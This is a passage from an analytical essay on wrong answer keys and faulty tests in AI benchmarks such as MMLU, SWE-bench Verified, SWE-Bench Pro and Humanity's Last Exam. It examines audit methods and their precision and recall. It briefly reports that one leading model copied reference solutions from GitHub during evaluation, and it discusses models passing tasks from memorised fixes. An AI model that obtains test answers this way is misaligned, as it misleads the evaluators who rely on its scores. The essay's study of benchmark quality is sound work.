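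The strength of the models also matters. All the models in the MMLU audit came from three leading developers. The cybersecurity group included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also three specialised models with only eight billion parameters each. Under a 50% rule, five weaker models can trigger a flag even if the two strongest agree with the key.

Unanimity is also not enough to show that a key is wrong if the questions are too hard for the models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers per question on medical exams. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those shared answers contradicted the key. On the much harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of the shared answers contradicted the key. A unanimity rule would therefore flag about 8% of MedQA and 23% of MedXpertQA, compared with 1.3% of the MMLU set. For most of the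 MedXpertQA flags to be right, more than 11% of that benchmark's keys would have to be wrong.

The significance of unanimous agreement also depends on the number of models. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* used only three models on MMStar, a set of questions about images. Its rules flagged 23.9% of the questions at some level of agreement, and 8.9% (134 questions) when every readable answer had to be the same. For 17 of those 134, only two models had given a readable answer.

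Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one model judged claims and another audited the result. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five. Independent choices among three verdicts would match one time in three. Using an auditor from a different model family didn't reduce the overlap, but using a smaller model from the same family did. Drawing the MMLU panel from three companies is sensible, but its models may still share mistakes.

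### Questions without one clear answer

The type of question may matter more than the subject. Two of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, AthenaBench and SecEval, supplied 89% of the flags but only 21% of the questions. RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice questions and supplied 53 flags. Plain multiple-choice questions about security generally produced few flags, even under the loose rule.

Many AthenaBench questions aren't multiple-choice. Some ask for a severity score in the standard CVSS format, which combines eight ratings, such as whether an attacker needs to log in and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality. Answers that differ in even one rating count as different. In a similar question from another of the benchmarks, the key gave a flaw high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, while most models gave it an impact on availability only. The official database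 lists both assessments, one by its own staff and one by the US cybersecurity agency. The checker ruled the key wrong because the description mentions only a denial of service. "Ambiguous" seems a better verdict because the two official assessments conflict, so even the 25% may be too high.

In SecEval, 927 of the 2,189 questions have more than one correct option, and a model gets no credit unless it names exactly the right set. The wording of some questions suggests a single choice. Depending on the model, 10% to 33% of answers to the 927 questions named only one option. If most models answer D where the key is A and D, they agree on an answer that differs from the key, but they may not have rejected A. Some SecEval questions could therefore be flagged because the models misunderstood the format.

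Flag precision in medicine also depends heavily on whether ambiguous questions count as errors. In *From Small to Large*, every model missed 107 questions, and the automated evaluator objected to 65 of them. It judged the key wrong in 18 cases and outdated in one. It found another option equally defensible in 22 cases and considered the other 24 questions ambiguous or flawed. Flag precision is 61% if every objection counts and 18% if the key has to be wrong or outdated. On the 445 questions where the four leading models disagreed with each other, the two figures are 13% and 1%.

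That study also tried a rule that falls between the two audits' rules. On 94 of the 107 missed questions, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same option. The evaluator's objection to the key stood for 59 of these 94 questions (63%), but its own answer matched the models' answer on only 45 (48%), so models can agree on a wrong answer even when the key is also wrong.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three disputed items from GPQA Diamond, with similarly mixed results. One had independent evidence that the key was wrong, one was ambiguous, and one repeated a wrong option. All seven runs had agreed on an answer different from the key on the first item, but the paper treats such agreement as a reason to review a label, not as evidence that the label is wrong.

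### What unanimity misses

The MMLU rule gained its precision by missing most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in the set, and the twelve models unanimously answered against 34 of them, leaving 51 unflagged. Flag recall measured against those corrections is therefore 40%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 51%.

A unanimity rule has inherently low recall because a single dissenting model removes the flag. If each of twelve models has a 93% chance of correctly answering a question with a wrong key, and their mistakes are independent, all twelve will be right only 42% of the time. At least eleven will be right 80% of the time, and at least ten 95% of the time. Real models' mistakes tend to fall on the same questions, so allowing one or two dissenters would help less than these figures suggest, but it still looks like a better first step than requiring only a bare majority.

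MMLU-Redux doesn't list every error, however. If its experts reviewed all 5,406 questions, they caught 34 of the 63 wrong keys that the unanimous flags exposed, or 54%. If they caught the same share of all wrong keys, their 85 corrections imply a total of about 157, or 2.9% of the set. The experts and the models together found 114, which would leave about 43 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that people are no more likely to spot an error the models flag than any other error. Obvious errors are probably easier for both to find, so the true total is probably higher.

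Contamination could explain some of the missed errors. Gema and colleagues suspected it because some 2024 models scored at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. But most of the faulty questions in those subjects had more than one right option (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), so a model could match the key on these without contamination by choosing one of the right answers.

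The cybersecurity audit gives a rough idea of how many more flags must be checked to find the errors a strict rule misses. At most 84 of its 254 confirmed errors could have come from unanimous flags, so a unanimity rule would have missed at least 170, or two-thirds. Finding those 170 means checking about 914 more flags, more than five per error. If the unanimous flags were no more precise than the others, it would be about four per error. For the MMLU flags, it was 1.1.

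Even the loose rule misses errors. The MMLU-Redux experts had reviewed all 100 computer security questions from MMLU, which make up one of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They found three wrong keys, while the majority rule flagged only two questions.

Another method is to skip the vote and ask a model whether each question and its key are sound. Gema and colleagues tried this with 2024 models. Claude 3 Opus, given passages retrieved from the web, flagged 84% of the faulty questions. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was only 28%, so most of its flags must have been wrong. Newer models probably raise far fewer false alarms, since the evaluator in *From Small to Large* flagged none of its 60 controls.

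### Which corrections can change a ranking

Correcting the wrong keys among the 69 unanimously flagged questions raises the models' scores but can't change their ranking, because all twelve models gave the same answer to each question. Each model gains the same 61 answers, or 1.1 percentage points. A wrong key can favour one of these models over another only if they disagree on the question, and the rule never flags such questions.

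A looser rule can change the models' ranking, though perhaps only slightly. Removing all 125 questions that the medical evaluator objected to raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The only change in ranking was between two DeepSeek models, which had been tied and ended up 0.3 points apart.

Gema and colleagues report much larger changes, but these are hard to interpret. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the questions and joint first on the sound ones. The original ranks come from a leaderboard of at least 56 models and the new ones from only ten, so most models would have moved up anyway. Llama was also only three points behind the leader on all the questions (57% against 60%).

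GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only the 83 sound questions counted. Removing faulty questions can't explain this drop. A score of 91% on all 131 questions means about 12 mistakes, and even if all of them were on sound questions, GPT-4 would still score about 85% on those. Something else must have changed between the two scores, perhaps the grading or the number of questions the model refused to answer.

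## Coding benchmarks whose tests reject correct programs

A coding benchmark's reference label for each task is a set of hidden tests that a program has to pass, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. The label is wrong if the tests reject a correct program or accept an incorrect one. Low scores can point to tests that are too strict, but a search that starts from failures will mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because those raise scores.

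### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In each case someone had reported a problem (an *issue*), and a developer had fixed it with a change that included new or edited tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the scoring works:

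1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. It writes a change to the code, called a *patch*.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the developer's fix is in place. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
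4. The patch earns credit only if every test passes.

The developer wrote the tests to confirm one fix, so the tests can depend on details missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message. OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified.

### The tasks that o3 did not reliably solve

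By early 2026 the best scores on Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem an engineer raised.

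They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts below follow from OpenAI's percentages.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the issue does not specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra functions that the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

The task pylint-4551 has tests of the first type in the table. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user opened an issue because pyreverse did not read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, but the test file begins by importing the function.

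Suppose a model writes a patch that makes Pyreverse draw the right diagram, but names its function something other than `get_annotation`. When the grader loads the test file, Python cannot find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error before running any tests in the file, so the grader rejects the patch without testing what it does.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover problems that the issue doesn't mention. The issue reports that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses one root, zero. The developer's change fixed that problem and two others, and the tests check all three. Models often fix the reported problem correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

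The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers did not review the other 362, so if their judgements were right, 16.4% is a lower bound on the benchmark's share of faulty tasks. The audit had no control tasks, so we don't know how often the same engineers would have found fault with a task that o3 always solves.

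### Two evaluators read all 500 tasks

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol evaluate every Verified task. Each evaluator read the issue and the tests, but not the developer's fix or any model-written patch, and judged whether the tests would pass every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write. A task counted as overspecified if both answered no.

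The pair of evaluators flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) as having tests that were too strict. On separate tasks with known verdicts, the pair flagged 100 of the 112 that earlier human audits had found too strict, and 4 of the 94 that annotators and leading coding systems had both treated as sound. Correcting for misses and false alarms at those rates barely changes the 23%. But the known tasks were clear cases, and the evaluators may do worse on borderline ones.

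The evaluators did not see any scores, so their verdicts can be used to check whether low scores go with overspecified tests. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. Difficulty explains only part of this difference. Among tasks that annotators thought would take under 15 minutes, the top submissions solved an average of 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

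Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the flagged tests to drop only the requirements that the issue did not specify. The rewritten tests still had to fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fix. The researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% now passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither evaluator had flagged. On these tasks, 29% of 417 patches then passed. Most of the passing patches came from five tasks, and a closer look at four of the five found patches that fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

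One flagged task, pylint-4661, is to make Pylint follow a standard that puts data in `~/.local/share`. The original test instead requires the folder for temporary cache files. None of the top 30 submissions passed it, but all 30 passed the loosened version. That version would also accept a folder that nothing in the issue justifies, such as `/tmp/pylint`, so passing it does not prove that a patch is correct. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat those gains as upper bounds.

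### How memorised answers hide faulty tasks

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, from the Django web framework. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it used that name in its solution.

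A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a faulty test that a competent programmer working from the issue alone would fail, so the test goes unflagged. If the 31 tasks are all among the 82 that the engineers found faulty, a search based on GPT-5.2's failures could have missed up to 38% of the faulty tasks. The search based on o3's failures may also have missed some, since the 138 would not include any faulty task whose fix o3 had memorised.

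To see how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview supplied details of the issue and the corrected pattern for checking usernames.

Passing an overspecified test doesn't prove contamination, though. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model may also guess the missing detail or infer it from the surrounding code. Their evaluators flagged four supposedly sound tasks whose tests required specific choices, such as the order of a list, yet nearly all the top submissions passed them.

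### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. People had added lists of requirements and function names to the issues, which should leave models less to guess. Within eight months the share of tasks the best models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. It published the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

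An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks (39%). Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | AI agents investigated, then a researcher decided | Five software engineers per task |
| Judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flags | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |

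The agents could inspect the project's code and run its tests. This matters because an instruction that looks vague on its own may be clear to someone who knows the rest of the project. After several independent rounds of investigation, a researcher read the summaries and made the decision.

The engineers first formed their own judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution. They could then consult the automated analysis or the record of a model's attempt before assigning a label and a severity. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review. Each engineer could reach an independent view at the start, but the automated analysis could still influence the label they recorded afterwards.

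OpenAI also reports that the engineers' categories for what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes this as the two sides agreeing in 74% of cases, but the figure doesn't measure how often they agreed that a task was broken. On that question, OpenAI says only that "not broken" was never the most common human label for a flagged task. If that statement covers all 286, it is unclear why the engineers' total is 249. The statement makes more sense if it refers to the 200 tasks from the agent-assisted review, in which case the engineers confirmed all 200 and added 49.

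Many of the extra tasks probably have tests that are too lenient. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) in the agent-assisted review. Without those tasks, the totals are much closer, at roughly 180 for the engineers and 170 for the agent-assisted review. So about a quarter of the benchmark has a different main fault, such as a strict test or a misleading instruction, that could make a correct program fail. The Decoder reports that in one OpenLibrary task, the instruction specified one space but the hidden test required two.

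OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate excludes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. For every 10% of those 445 that are broken, the benchmark-wide share would rise by about six percentage points. This audit had no control tasks either, so part of the 87% could be due to the panel being strict.

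### Independent checks of the same benchmark

A day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark. The audit drew on analyses by Claude and most often found lenient tests. One task asks for user registration without an email address, but both of its tests supply one.

The post also gives an example of a test that requires a wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, had an operator meant to check whether a value is absent from a list, but the developers mistakenly made it identical to the one that checks whether the value is present. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and requires the answer "false". The developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had kept the old test. A commenter on the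 post reported auditing the whole benchmark, finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after telling the benchmark's makers.

In a later audit, Aggarwal and Hu's two evaluators flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%) as overspecified. The engineers in OpenAI's audit flagged a similar share, 34%, but their figure includes lenient tests and the 35% doesn't. The evaluators therefore suspected around 80 more tasks of being unfair to correct programs than the engineers had. Some of those may be real faults among the 445 unflagged tasks, and others may be false alarms. Aggarwal and Hu couldn't measure the false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro because they had no tasks from it that were known to be sound.

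*SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to score the tests for quality, and people reviewed the results. It kept 461 tasks and rejected the other 37%. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed only the 113 tasks (15%) with published evidence of a fault. For three of these, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests.

Datacurve, a company, checked patches instead of tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random and had a language model judge the patches of ten systems. By the model's verdicts, the tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The rates for Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had an interest in that comparison and used a model as the judge, but random sampling avoided choosing tasks by their scores.

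### The makers repair their benchmark

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a new version, built with Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes two audits that flagged 200 tasks. In the first, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed its findings. In the second, a model searched failed runs for patches that followed a reasonable reading of the instruction. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

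Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking every flag. Of the 200 tasks, the team discarded 89, edited 68 and left 43 unchanged. Before release, a final review went through the whole benchmark, flagged or not, and edited 340 tasks beyond those already corrected for a confirmed flag. The paper's counts can be rearranged to show what the flags had found and what they had missed:

| Main fault | Confirmed flags | Edits from the final review |
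|---|---|---|
| Instruction omits something the tests require | 47 | 94 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 13 | 2 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 19 | 228 |
| Tests too weak | 33 | 1 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 22 | 0 |
| Rewording that fixes no fault | – | 15 |
| Total | 134 | 340 |

By these counts, 67% of the flags were confirmed. Only 79 of the 200 (40%) led to a fault that could make a correct program fail (the table's first three rows). The other confirmed flags were for tasks that were too easy to pass.

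The final review, unlike OpenAI's audits, allows a rough estimate of the share of faulty tasks that the flags caught. It found 96 tasks whose instructions omitted or contradicted something in the tests, and the confirmed flags included another 60, for a total of 156. The flags caught fewer than half of these, even if every flagged task in the final review counts as caught. Many of the missed faults may never have caused a model to fail, since most of the repairs only add an exact value, name or order that a capable model could have guessed.

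The makers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), about twice OpenAI's estimate. However, 223 of the 480 needed changes only to the files that control grading, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when only a small part was needed.

If an instruction left out a required behaviour, the engineers added it rather than loosening the tests. If the fault lay in the tests, they usually discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a program from the new instruction. The edit went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking a reviewer whether the wording is clear, though it shows only that one person could succeed.

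One repaired task asks a program to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models returned "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No model had passed, but all five systems tested did once the instruction said to remove ".app". Of the 27 instruction repairs the team examined, 18 were to tasks that no earlier system had solved, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. The tests had not changed, so the earlier failures were probably due to the missing information.

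Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. The makers also blocked internet access during the test, because one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those 351. Copying the developer's fix hides an overspecified test, just as memorising the fix does.

### Checking passes as well as failures

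Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, examined only patches that had passed their benchmark's tests. For each patch, an AI agent wrote new tests based on the task's instructions and kept the ones that the reference solution passed. If the patch failed one, a second agent checked that the instructions really required the tested behaviour. Across five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34%) failed at least one such test, and an audit of failures would have missed all of them.

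Adding tests to catch wrong patches can also make a benchmark too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS, a set of stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, initially had this problem. Its developers inspected the new tests and found some that were tied to the reference patch's behaviour in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before using the set.

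In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had people judge both passes and failures. Their benchmark tests agents that use online tools, such as a service for stock prices. To create a task, one model carries out a request and another turns the record of its work into a list of required results. For a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google, an agent must fetch a year of share prices with either of two listed tools. An agent that uses an equally good but unlisted tool fails. The test also replays recorded responses, so a request that the original model never made returns an error.

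The annotators reviewed all 750 results of one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and produced 975 judgements:

| | People judged it a pass | People judged it a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pass | 488 | 26 | 514 |
| Automatic failure | 230 | 231 | 461 |
| Total | 718 | 257 | 975 |

Human reviewers overturned 50% of the automatic failures but only 5% of the automatic passes. The passes served as controls, and the difference shows that the scorer is too strict, at least for this model.

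The table also shows how much reviewing only the failures would have distorted the score. The automatic verdicts counted 53% of the judgements as passes. Correcting only the failures would raise this to 76%, while correcting the passes as well gives 74%. The difference is small because few passes were wrong. If 34% of them had been wrong, as in the TestJack study, the fully corrected figure would have been about 58%.

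Kamiński and colleagues call the scoring reliable and cite a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76. That number measures how much the annotators agreed with each other about whether the scorer was right. The scorer matched the annotators' judgments 74% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.46 when calculated from the table's totals.

Some of the strictness comes from the tasks themselves. The researchers rescored the original successful run for each of the 750 tasks, and 104 of the runs did not produce every result their task required. Agents passed those 104 tasks 12% of the time and the others 55% of the time. Removing the 104 tasks raised every model's score by about six points and left the ranking unchanged.

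## Expert-written exams: Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The coding audits looked for faulty tasks among those that models had failed. In Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), nearly every question is one that models had failed, because the organisers made this an entry requirement. They wanted an exam that the best models of 2024 could not pass, since those models already scored over 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and people with graduate degrees reviewed them. The exam still had many wrong answer keys, partly because of the entry requirement.

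### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted each question with its answer and a written solution. Software then put the question to four leading models, or six if it had no image. A short-answer question went on to human review only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go on if one model succeeded, since a model might guess the right option.

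A question with a wrong key nearly always passes such a filter. A model that answers it correctly is marked wrong, and a model that makes a mistake rarely makes the same one as the question's author. The filter therefore removes sound questions that are too easy but keeps questions with wrong keys, whether they are easy or hard.

Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions and get the key wrong on 50 of them (5%). The models solve 80% of the other 950, so the filter drops 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys. The exam then has 240 questions, of which 50, or about 21%, have a wrong key.

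This is the same calculation as for flag precision, with r = 1 and f = 20%, except that the builder of a hard exam publishes the flagged items. The stronger the models, the more the wrong keys build up:

| Share of sound questions the models solve | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
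| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |

HLE's counts give a rough idea of how strong this effect could have been. The software logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. If those 13,000 included every attempt with a wrong key, wrong keys were over five times as common among them as among all attempts. The true factor is uncertain because many attempts were probably versions of the same question, which contributors could change and resubmit.

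Human review after the filter can bring the error rate back down, but it has to be very thorough. In the worked example, reviewers would need to find 40 of the 50 wrong keys to get back to the original 5%. HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. They mainly checked questions against the guidelines and helped question writers improve their submissions. The questions typically require graduate-level expertise, so five minutes is often too short to redo the work.

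Other faults pass the filter in the same way. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the key, so a question could look hard because GPT-4o marked a correct answer wrong. A question could also look hard because its author had an unusual reading in mind. The organisers rewarded questions that got through the filter, offering $5,000 for each of the 50 best, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone with an accepted question.

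After the release, the organisers ran a bounty programme for error reports and hired students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, choosing candidates that a model answered correctly only with web search. Removing these questions can only have raised the share of wrong keys a little further, since a model had matched their keys.

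### The audit of the chemistry and biology questions

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tested its agents on HLE and noticed errors in the answer key. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An agent searched the literature for evidence on each question, and experts checked what it found. FutureHouse estimated that published research conflicts with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

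According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the figure covers "incorrect or misleading" answers, so it may include some ambiguous items as well as label errors.

The 3.7-point margin looks too narrow. It equals one standard error for a sample of 150 questions, which suggests that the experts judged about half of the 321. If so, the usual 95% margin would be about 5 points for these 321 questions and about 7 points for questions of this kind in general.

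One disputed question asks what adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, have been recorded eating in the wild. Several options are species from New Zealand. One argument for ruling them out is that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so no such record can exist. But according to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand in the late 19th or early 20th century, though the insects never became established. The argument therefore fails, but the key could still be right, because perhaps nobody recorded what those insects ate. A reviewer could easily spend more than five minutes on this question and still not settle it.

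FutureHouse took a whole subject area rather than picking questions by their scores, so the 29% is an estimate of the error rate in that area. Every one of those questions had already passed HLE's difficulty filter, so the 29% is also an estimate of the filter's precision as a flag for wrong keys. Contributors could have produced this rate without being careless. If the models could solve 80% of the sound drafts, as in the worked example, and human review caught none of the errors, an error rate of just under 8% among the drafts would be enough to give 29% in the exam.

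### One expert's objection or a majority's

Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had run a review of biology, chemistry and health questions in which several experts judged each question and its author could answer any objections. The review found an *expert disagreement rate* of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

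| Review | Questions | What counted against a question | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's authors | Sample of 300 from the whole exam | Objection that survived the author's reply | 15.4% |
| HLE's authors | Biology, chemistry and health | Objection that survived further review and the author's reply | About 18% |
| HLE's authors | Biology, chemistry and health | Objection by any one expert | 25% |
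| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology without images | Conflict with published research | 29% |

The gap between 25% and 29% is small enough to be chance. So the two sides mostly agree on how often an expert will object to one of these answer keys, but disagree on how many objections are needed to count a key as wrong.

An example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and three experts judge every question independently. Each expert has an 80% chance of rejecting a wrong key and a 5% chance of rejecting a right one.

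| A key counts as wrong if it is rejected by | Wrong keys rejected | Right keys rejected | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one expert | 149 | 121 | 27% |
| at least two experts | 134 | 6 | 14% |
| all three experts | 77 | 0 | 8% |

The experts and the questions are the same in each row, but the reported error rate runs from 8% to 27%. The one-objection rule finds nearly every wrong key, so it is useful for deciding which keys to recheck. But it gives a poor estimate of the error rate, because almost half of the keys it rejects are right. The estimate gets worse as the panel grows, and would reach 34% with five such experts.

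Real experts aren't independent, and counting their votes can't establish which of them is right. Phan and colleagues argue for consulting more than one expert because, in several cases, one reviewer knew of decisive evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed a key the others could not verify. A lone dissenter on an HLE question may also be the only reviewer who knows that the key is out of date, just as a lone member of the ImageNet panel sometimes noticed a detail that overturned the majority's view.

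Letting question authors reply also affects the figure. An author can supply missing evidence, but also has a reason to defend a question that earned them a place on the paper and perhaps a prize. In the health-focused review, an expert objected to 25% of the questions and the final figure was 18%, so the fuller process cleared more than a quarter of the questions with an objection. It would help to know how many were cleared because of new evidence and how many because the other experts disagreed with the objection.

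Phan and colleagues give two more reasons why outside reviewers might object to a sound question. First, some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not turn up. This is a fair point about FutureHouse's method, but if nobody outside one laboratory can check a key, we can't tell from the score whether a model that contradicts it is wrong or has found a mistake. Second, some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, even if none is perfect. Reviewers who didn't know this might reject the best available answer for being imperfect.

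The 15.4% for the whole exam comes from the later of two audits, each of 300 questions. The organisers used the earlier audit to identify the kinds of question that tended to be imprecise, such as those that depended on rounded numbers or came from contributors with low acceptance rates. They removed or revised similar questions before drawing the new sample. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. If all the disputed keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

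### HLE-Verified asks for proof that a key is right

The reviews above accepted a key unless experts objected to it. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions and accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both it and its answer were sound. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, most of them outside its Qwen team, which develops language models.

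The review had two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the author's solution. Several models also tried the question, with up to eight attempts counted, and software compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and made the decision. Failure by several strong models could trigger another review, but agreement among the models did not count as proof.

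In the second stage, two independent teams of experts each proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and models also suggested repairs. The in-house experts then chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as they could while preserving what each question was meant to test. Questions that nobody could settle went into a separate group, each with a note on the kind of specialist needed.

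| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as written | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

More than 27% of HLE's keys may be right, because the table's revised and uncertain groups could also include correct keys. A question could be placed in the revised group because of a mistake in its written solution, which isn't used in scoring. The uncertain group includes questions that may be sound. In physics, engineering and the humanities, for example, the reviewers couldn't decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers they had not accepted at first.

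The paper's test results allow a better estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect a score. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and reported separate scores for the questions whose wording or answer key they had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points on the full set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

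If questions with images are similar, a rate of 26% would mean that about 650 of the 2,500 questions had a changed wording or key. The other 500 or so revisions would then affect only the written solution. Not all of the 650 would have had wrong keys. In computer science, 95% of the faults in the wording were notation or terminology errors, but in biology and medicine, 97% of the faults in the answers were plain wrong answers.

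One of these wrong answers concerns a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The reviewers changed the answer to the midbrain, which contains the nucleus of that nerve.

A computer science correction is more debatable. The question concerns *speculative decoding*, in which a small "draft" model proposes the next words and a larger model accepts or rejects them, and asks for the expected acceptance rate if the same model plays both parts. The larger model accepts a proposed word with probability min(1, P/Q), where P is the probability it gives that word and Q is the probability the draft model gives it. If the models are identical, P equals Q and the rate is exactly 1, which is the new key. The old key was "less than 1", because graphics chips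 can produce slightly different numbers when they run the same model in two ways. An engineer who ran the test on real hardware might well see a rate just below 1, so another panel could have called the item ambiguous.

### Corrected questions turn out to be easier

The new answer keys raised every model's score but hardly changed the ranking. The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming the changed questions make up 26% of the set.

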